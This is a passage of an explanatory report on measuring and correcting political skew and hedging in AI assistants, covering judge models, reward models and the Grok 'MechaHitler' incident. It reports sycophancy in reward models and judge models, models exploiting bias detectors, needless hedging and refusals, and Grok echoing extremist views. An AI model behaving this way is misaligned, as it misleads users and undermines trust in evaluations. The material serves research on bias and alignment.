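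A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers in random order and weren't told which had used memory.

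ChatGPT's answers vary even when the settings stay the same, so the researchers subtracted that variation:

memory effect = average gap between memory-on and memory-off answers − average gap between answers with the same setting

Memory changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, counting changes in either direction. In a separate calculation, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party when memory was on. That is about 0.08 points, equivalent to moving one answer in twelve by a single point.

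The average shift is therefore small, but individual answers can change a lot. With memory off, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that the judges rated 0. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting made such a recommendation.

Personalisation can move an answer towards the user's party and also make it more neutral. A Republican in Ohio asked whom to vote for and named prescription drug costs as the main concern. On the judges' scale, the answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. The researchers chose these two examples for illustration, so they don't indicate how often each kind of change occurs.

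These results are preliminary. The comparison could also miss some personalisation, because a model may still receive a user's name and approximate location when memory is off. The study measures how answers change with the user, not whether ChatGPT leans left or right overall. It is still better evidence of what voters saw than a test through the API.

### One set of models, several rankings

The *Post* test and Phan and colleagues' benchmark both included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model versions and DeepSeek's result in the *Post* test come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Phan and colleagues also tested the three models on Anthropic's paired prompts.

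| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Post*: left-leaning arguments only (lower is more balanced) | 80% | 7% | 70% |
| Sentiment Consistency | 38.0% | 40.5% | 33.2% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 76.3% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| Average of the two consistency scores | 57.2% | 56.6% | 56.0% |
| Anthropic's even-handedness | 90% | 91% | 82% |

Gemini is far more balanced than DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 in the *Post* test, and GPT-5.5 is the least balanced. GPT-5.5 ranks first on the average consistency score, though all three models are within about one point of each other. DeepSeek is the best of the three on helpfulness and the worst on Anthropic's test.

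These results are compatible because the tests use different kinds of prompts. The *Post* asked open questions, so it measured which arguments a model offers when nobody has requested a side. Most paired prompts request a side. If GPT-5.5 argued against the death penalty when asked an open question, but wrote equally good essays for and against it on request, it would fail the *Post* test and pass Anthropic's.

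Equal help for each side is probably the more useful measure for a student who wants help with a debate speech, but the model's default answer matters more for someone who asks whether the death penalty is justified and reads only the first answer. A single ranking of assistants by "political bias" does not show this difference.

### Questionnaires

Many earlier studies gave models political quizzes designed for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave such quizzes to seven chatbots and found that most had guardrails against taking political positions, but that these were easy to circumvent except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher who gets past a guardrail may learn what the model would choose if forced to, but ordinary users may never see that choice.

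*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz with 62 statements and four possible answers to each. The quiz places people on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The study covered 14 languages and 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other features. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, which suggests that this familiar finding isn't just an accident of one prompt. But their exact positions depended heavily on the instructions, language and answer format. They also changed when a model had to explain its reasoning before answering.

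A position near the centre is especially hard to interpret because random answers average out there, so a small model with poor comprehension of the statements can look moderate. The quiz also weights its statements very unevenly. According to Debevc and colleagues, 18 of them determine the economic score and 43 the social score, while one, about monopolies and free markets, affects neither.

### Artificial prompts

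Open-ended prompts avoid forced choices, but they can still be unlike anything a person would type. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared real prompts from chat logs with prompts made by filling a topic into a template and prompts written by a language model that had seen real examples. People ranked the real prompts as the most realistic 39% of the time, the model-written ones 36% and the templated ones 25%. Language models doing the same task ranked the templated ones first only 16% of the time.

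A model that recognises a test may answer it differently from a real request. Chalkidis asked models to judge prompts but did not check whether recognising a template changed their answers.

Templated and model-written prompts gave systematically different measures of lean for the same model, topic and user stance. The difference was clearest for neutral prompts, where templates exaggerated the model's lean in the direction suggested by the phrase inserted into the template. An auditor could therefore attribute to the model a slant that came from her own question. Phan and colleagues' benchmark relies on templates, so its scores may not carry over to ordinary conversations. A template should matter less when an auditor compares two answers to the same wording, but the names inserted into it can still carry a slant.

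### Judges with their own leanings

A judge model may share the skew it is supposed to detect. If it has learned that one side's claims need more caution, it may rate an extra caveat on that side as good practice rather than unequal treatment. In several of these tests, the judge also graded its own answers or those of a closely related model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself in Anthropic's test, GPT-5 thinking did so in OpenAI's, and GPT-5.5 did so in Phan and colleagues' benchmark.

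There is some evidence that the choice of judge didn't determine the results. Phan and colleagues report that their ranking of models stayed the same with other judges. When Anthropic compared judges, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual even-handedness grades, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. The two judges' overall scores for the models correlated at 0.86. But there were only six models, and one scored far below the rest, so the correlation could be high even if the judges ranked the top models differently. Two judges can also agree because they miss the same things.

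As judges, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it, or when one side got noticeably better arguments. Claude marked both kinds of pair down. So a judge that tolerates evasive answers can make an evasive model look fair, even when it has the same written criteria as a stricter judge.

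A judge model can also favour text that resembles the output of related models. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) reused Anthropic's 1,350 pairs to test models they had trained on text from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They warn that their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, may have favoured writing similar to that of its own model family, so they treat their results only as evidence of the direction of an effect.

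Abboud and colleagues did more than most to check their judge. They used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, tested no Claude models, and presented each pair of answers in both orders. A second model from a different developer rescored everything, and two people graded 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Both judges also rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden. This made little difference, which suggests that the judges weren't simply reacting to particular countries. A political audit could hide the names of parties and politicians in the same way, although the arguments would often reveal the side.

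### Developers grading themselves

A developer that tests its own assistant chooses the prompts, the settings, the judge and the definition of success. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its website, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. It had also trained Claude on related traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A high score therefore shows that Anthropic came close to its own target, but a test that defined bias differently could find a problem.

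In Anthropic's own test, Claude finished slightly behind Gemini and Grok. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so others could repeat the test. When Phan and colleagues did so with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%, level with GPT-5.5 and one point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, compared with 96% for Grok 4 in Anthropic's test. This difference doesn't show that either test was wrong, because the Grok versions were different and the settings may have been too.

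OpenAI published sample questions and a simplified version of its judge's instructions with its results, but an outsider would need more to repeat the test exactly. Outside researchers can have interests too. Phan and colleagues, for example, use their benchmark to promote their own training method for making models more consistent.

### What these tests can't say about raters

These tests measure skew in an assistant's behaviour, but none shows that raters caused it. Some of the differences can't have come from raters, because they appeared without any new training. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's website instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39% to 51% and its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64% to 52%. In the Princeton study, changing the memory setting alone moved ChatGPT's answers towards the user's party.

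ChatGPT's left-leaning answers in the *Post* test could likewise come from pretraining text, supervised examples, written rules or ratings. Only OpenAI could ask earlier versions of the model the same questions to see when the lean appeared.

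## How can the skew be corrected, and at what cost?

A developer who finds that her assistant hedges needlessly about nuclear power can try to correct this skew by changing the ratings, the reward model, the training objective or the assistant itself. If the skew came from the raters, new ratings remove its cause, but they are slow and expensive to collect. The other fixes are faster and can also reduce a skew that came from pretraining text, but they need an automatic way to detect it, and a model can learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

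### Better ratings

The cheapest first step is to rewrite the raters' instructions. OpenAI's early instruction to reward humility probably contributed to InstructGPT's unnecessary hedges. Under a clearer rule, raters would reward hedges when the evidence is uncertain and penalize them when the subject is merely sensitive. Most raters can't tell how settled a question is, so they would also need a short summary of the evidence, such as the mortality figures for coal and nuclear power. The developer could reuse one summary for hundreds of comparisons, but the ratings would then depend heavily on what the summary's writers chose to include.

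A wider pool of raters helps if the skew comes from one group's tastes, but it won't help much if every group shares the norm behind the skew. For example, liberals and conservatives may disagree about nuclear power and still agree that an assistant should sound balanced about it. Balanced ratings may also come too late, since Liu and colleagues found that DPO with balanced data left an existing lean almost unchanged.

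If users reward answers that repeat their own misconceptions, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, having someone else judge the answers should help. This is easy to arrange with paid raters but not with thumbs-up clicks. Changing the judge also wouldn't remove the effect of a misconception, or a taste for hedging, that most people share.

Developers can also ask raters separately which answer is more accurate and which is more acceptable from an assistant. Suppose 80 of 100 raters who have seen the mortality figures call the flat nuclear answer more accurate, while 60 of 100 find the hedged one more acceptable. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the flat answer scores 1.39 higher on accuracy and 0.41 lower on acceptability. If the developer combines the scores with weights that sum to 1, the flat answer wins unless acceptability gets more than about 77% of the weight.

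The developer then sets that weighting instead of leaving it to each rater. A rater who answers both questions might let one judgment influence the other, so different people should probably answer each one.

A reward model can also preserve raters' disagreement instead of averaging it. *Distributional Preference Learning* describes a method that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the earlier example, 60 raters put the flat nuclear answer first and 40 put it last, so its scores would be far apart, while the hedged answer's scores would be closer together. The developer can see from these scores that raters disagree, but not who is right. If, to be cautious, she picks the answer that its harshest critics dislike least, the hedged answer wins again. The spread of scores is useful mainly if it leads her to find out why the 40 objected.

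### Altered answers for the reward model

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried to correct reward models with counterfactual pairs, which are two answers that differ in one trait and as little else as possible. The traits they studied were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They count an answer as vague if it makes many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones, much as the evasive nuclear answer does.

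To measure each bias, researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to increase the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both answers in each pair were rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected them about equally. People judged 100 pairs for each trait, with three votes per pair. On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority vote on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness and jargon.

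In the reward models' training data, raters showed only a slight preference for some of these traits. When only one of two answers used structured formatting such as lists, they chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the controlled pairs, the five traits had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's. A reward model can therefore exaggerate raters' preference for a trait, or even favour a trait that people mildly dislike, before preference optimisation begins.

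Adding new comparisons to the training data can reduce the skew. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. After further training, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. The gap between how often the models and people chose the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, though the results varied by trait.

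| Trait | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

The method trains a reward model to penalize a trait rather than give it no weight, because the new comparisons show the trait only in losing answers. This is a problem if the model wasn't overvaluing the trait to begin with. Before the extra training, the reward models chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and lists about as often. The training moved them further from people's choices.

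However, if people prefer the hedged nuclear answer because the subject is touchy, a successful repair should make the reward model disagree with them more often. Measuring success by agreement with people would then count the repair as a mistake.

To correct uneven hedging, a developer would need preference pairs that favor plain answers over needlessly hedged ones on settled questions, and hedged answers over overconfident ones on open questions. Both sets should include touchy and safe subjects, so that the reward model can't use touchiness to predict which answer is preferred. Someone would still have to decide which questions are settled.

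### Editing the reward model's activations

A reward model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues correct biases by editing the activations, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. For uncertainty, they gave a reward model many answers in two versions, one plain and one opening with a phrase of doubt. They averaged the activations for each version and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that represents hedging, and the edit removes it:

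edited h = h − α · (p · h) · p

Here h is the original list of activations, and p is the hedging direction scaled to length 1. The product p · h measures how much of h lies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a hedged answer has 3 units along the direction, a plain one has none, and the model's score drops by 0.5 points per unit. Without the edit, the hedged answer gets a 1.5-point penalty. Setting α = 1 removes the penalty, and α = 1.5 turns it into a bonus of 0.75 points.

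The edit reduced the penalty on hedging in all five reward models. Each model still scored plain answers higher on questions where it could identify the correct answer, but it scored hedged answers higher on questions it got wrong. The edit seems to have reduced a general bias against hedging while leaving the models sensitive to their own uncertainty. Their average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test, stayed at 70.1%.

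In a related test, Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence levels. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and checked which version a reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should score the high-confidence version highest on questions it can get right. For three of the models, the table gives the correlation between the confidence level scored highest and the model's ability to get the question right.

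| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

The full edit doubled the first model's calibration but badly damaged the other two models' calibration. A developer would have to tune the edit's strength for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

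The method failed to correct sycophancy. The reward models favoured a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this rate without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The direction for agreement seems to carry useful information as well as bias.

An edit that removes a general dislike of hedging could even worsen the nuclear answer. In the earlier formula, the advantage of hedging was a · open + b · touchy − c, where c was the general dislike of uncertainty. Setting c to zero, with the other invented numbers unchanged, gives these rates of hedging after training at β = 5:

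| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling water (settled, safe) | 5% | 30% |
| Yawning (open, safe) | 14% | 54% |
| Nuclear power (settled, touchy) | 76% | 96% |
| Minimum wage (open, touchy) | 90% | 98% |

The assistant becomes less overconfident about yawning but almost always hedges on nuclear power. Fixing the nuclear answer would require removing b, the extra preference for hedging on touchy subjects. That preference depends on both the wording and the subject, so a single direction may not capture it.

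### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and change what training maximises. Shapira and colleagues choose the policy closest to what ordinary training would produce, among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy. The solution is to subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with the user's false belief. The same algebra works for any yes-or-no trait.

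Training leaves a trait's share unchanged when m₁ equals m₀, the averages of exp(β · r) among the base policy's answers with and without the trait. Subtracting λ from the scores multiplies m₁ by exp(−β · λ), and setting the result equal to m₀ gives:

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

If the calculated penalty λ is negative, none is needed. For the 60–40 vote, every answer that endorses the conclusion scores 0.405 above the rest, so λ is 0.405 at any β. With this penalty, a model that endorsed the conclusion in 10% of its answers before training at β = 10 would still do so in 10% afterwards, rather than 87%.

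When scores vary within a group, the average reward gap is the wrong penalty. In the earlier example with flat, hedged and evasive nuclear answers, the gap in favour of endorsement was nearly 0.5, but at β = 1 the right penalty is only about 0.19. Subtracting the whole gap would lower endorsement from 33% to 28%.

At β = 5, endorsement falls without a penalty, so the penalty should apply to hedging. Subtracting about 0.44 from the hedged answer's score keeps its share at 33%, instead of the 82% it would otherwise reach. Training still removes nearly all the evasive answers, so the flat answer's share rises from 33% to about 67%.

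The penalty preserves any skew in the base policy. If pretraining and supervised tuning produced a model that hedges on nuclear power 80% of the time, the penalised model will also hedge 80% of the time. A larger penalty could lower that figure, but the developer would then need to know the right figure.

A penalty also requires a reliable detector of the trait. Suppose half of a model's answers endorse a conclusion, and half of those do so only by implication, through their choice of facts. If the detector missed the implied endorsements, they would go unpenalised. At β = 5, with the 0.405 gap, total endorsement would still rise to 81%, compared with 88% without any penalty. The penalty would mainly replace explicit endorsements with implied ones, which would then make up most of the total.

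Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. This holds only the average constant, so a trait could become more common on one subject and less common on another. They haven't tested either version in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal during best-of-N selection. It is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves more of a model's other qualities than a cruder one.

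### Training an assistant to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues developed Political Consistency Training to correct an assistant's answers directly. They trained Qwen3-14B on roughly 500 prompts for helpfulness and 500 for balance, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for both.

On the helpfulness prompts, the judge scores each answer from 0, for a refusal or extreme hedging, to 5, for a direct and thoughtful reply. On the balance prompts, it compares the answer with two examples that Gemini wrote beforehand, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and places it on a scale from 1 to 5. The midpoint earns the highest reward. The judge also grades the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 2. The system converts both grades into rewards and multiplies them.

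Multiplication keeps the model from earning much with empty neutrality. The table uses invented values between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says only that the issue is complex | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Useful but one-sided | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Useful and balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.81 |

The system multiplies the grades, so the evasive answer scores about 12% as high as the best one. If it added them, the evasive answer would score about 60% as high.

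After training, the model's Sentiment Consistency, the benchmark's score for rhetorical symmetry, rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its Helpfulness Consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both scores were higher than those of every frontier model in the comparison. Instructions alone had improved Claude Opus 4.7's symmetry but reduced its helpfulness.

GPT-5.5 graded these results, so the improvement isn't just a fit to the judge used in training. But both judges used the same list of rhetorical techniques, which makes the improvement on this benchmark less surprising. Anthropic's paired prompts are a more independent test, and on them the model's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, while its refusals fell from 4% to zero. The share of answers that acknowledged opposing views rose only from 39% to 43%, so the model doesn't seem to have become even-handed by adding a counterargument to everything.

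The training reduced the model's political lean without removing it. On a scale based on simulated preferences of US politicians, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Kamala Harris is at −9.6 on this scale and Mitt Romney at +9.5.

False balance is the main danger of rewarding a midpoint. Suppose Gemini wrote one example claiming nuclear power is far safer than coal, and another claiming it is far more dangerous. An answer halfway between them might say the two are about equally safe, which is false. Phan and colleagues anticipate this problem. They list giving equal weight to unequal arguments as a manipulative technique, and they intend the training not to change consensus positions.

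A judge that knows the mortality evidence might therefore give the flat answer the top score, but that depends on the judge, and neither consistency score measures accuracy directly. Phan and colleagues also warn that if the two examples for a topic are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided idea of balance. The method is easier to defend on abortion, where no study can show that the midpoint is wrong.

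### Labelling slanted feedback

In evaluation-conditioned training, Harris and colleagues keep slanted feedback but label each example with a description of the evaluator it was meant to satisfy. When the model is in use, the developer supplies a label describing a better evaluator. The researchers hope the model will have learned how answers vary with the evaluator and can extend that pattern to an evaluator it never encountered in training.

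In their political experiment, they trained a Llama model on answers written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked it to answer under a new label, "UNBIASED", and tested it on Anthropic's paired prompts.

| Training | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Slanted answers, no labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted answers, shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted answers, correct labels | 64.8% |
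| No further training | 82.0% |

Correct labels undid a little under half of the damage from the slanted answers. The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the model used what the labels meant and didn't just benefit from extra text in the prompt. But a developer who could avoid the slanted data would do better, at least on this measure. The untrained model refused more often, though, in 8.7% of cases compared with 0.5%.

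The second experiment tested sycophancy about one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and a Qwen model had to say whether it was right. The model earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with it, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was meant to be. If the points for agreeing were evenly spread, agreeing and correcting would earn about the same on average, so a model without labels would have little reason to correct the user.

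The model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums with labels and with the evaluator described at the end as 0% suggestible, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.4% before training. The 21.6% is an average of very uneven results, and three of the nine training runs did not reduce the sycophancy.

A developer could try the same approach with human ratings by labelling each one with whether the rater had seen the evidence and whether the rating was anonymous. The developer could then ask the model for answers that would satisfy an informed, anonymous rater. This requires accurate records of how each rater worked. It also assumes that a model can extrapolate from subtle differences between raters, which is harder than learning from openly partisan answers or a stated level of suggestibility.

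### Whose norms does a judge model carry?

Written principles offer another way to avoid raters' biases. Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports training on explicit rules or on feedback from models, because the problem begins with human preferences. But a model used as a judge has biases too. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave pairs of answers, one more sycophantic than the other, to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models chose the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

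Those judges were assistants that their developers had tuned, so they may have learned some of this preference from earlier raters. A developer who replaces her raters with such a judge could bring back a stronger version of the same preference.

One practical advantage of judge models is that a developer can test them cheaply before training. She could give a judge the flat and hedged answers about nuclear power together with the mortality figures, then do the same with flat and hedged answers about yawning. If the judge prefers the hedge only on nuclear power, she could reword the principle and try again. She could also give the same principle to a different judge. If the preference disappears, it probably came from the first judge rather than the principle.

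### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this by penalizing long answers. They trained a small Llama model with one of Skywork's V2 reward models and deducted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
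| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |
| Ability of stated confidence to separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The length penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change. Hedges add length, and reward models already tend to score them lower, so training with the penalty discourages them in two ways. Brevity may also have reduced accuracy directly, by leaving the model less room to work out an answer.

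Penalising length would make "some argue" appear less often in answers to the nuclear question, but it would also remove warranted hedges from answers about yawning. A developer who checked only the nuclear question might think she had fixed the answer, and she would miss the loss of those hedges.

Most tests of reward models can't detect such substitutions because they score a fixed set of answers, whereas training changes which answers the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, an overcorrection and a substitution can produce identical results on such a test, even if the tester knows the real quality of every answer. In principle, the tester can solve this problem by testing the answers that models write before and after the repair, provided the test measures the right traits.

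A survey led by Lamparth and Fein covered 30 published works on correcting these biases and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success, though the corrections may still have worked. Twelve of the works reported better results from the corrected models but didn't report whether other unwanted traits had changed. The survey includes the study of activation edits, which Lamparth and Fein also led. When they retested that study's edit for length bias by using the reward models to pick the best of many answers, quality improved with four of the five models and fell with the other.

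They recommend testing a repair with at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. A developer concerned about uneven hedging should also report how often the model hedges or evades on settled questions and on open ones. Even after thorough testing, the repair could have replaced the original skew with another that the tests didn't measure.

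### Grok in July 2025

xAI's changes to Grok are an example of a correction that was too broad. Over the July 4 weekend, the company added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The prompt also told Grok to treat viewpoints in the media as biased, as The Decoder reported. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, connects Grok's behaviour partly with Elon Musk's wish to avoid anything "woke".

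Grok then posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday, July 8.

xAI later gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* quotes its statement that an update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The New Arab reports that these told Grok to reply "just like a human" and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. In xAI's account, Grok began to echo users' extremist views in order to engage them.

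Both explanations concern instructions, so the episode isn't evidence about raters or preference training. It also doesn't show that correcting a left-wing lean leads to extremism, because an instruction to match the tone of other people's posts could produce extremist replies to extremist posts whatever the model's politics.

The Grok case shows the danger of encouraging boldness on sensitive subjects in general. If the weekend instruction contributed, Grok acted on the permission to be politically incorrect and ignored the requirement for evidence. A developer who wants to fix the nuclear answer should tell the model to state well-supported findings plainly, whatever the subject. An instruction to be less cautious about controversial topics would also remove hedges from the minimum wage answer, where the evidence justifies them.

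xAI could at least delete its instructions quickly. An overcorrection that a model had learned in training would take longer to fix, because the developer would have to train the model again or go back to an earlier version.
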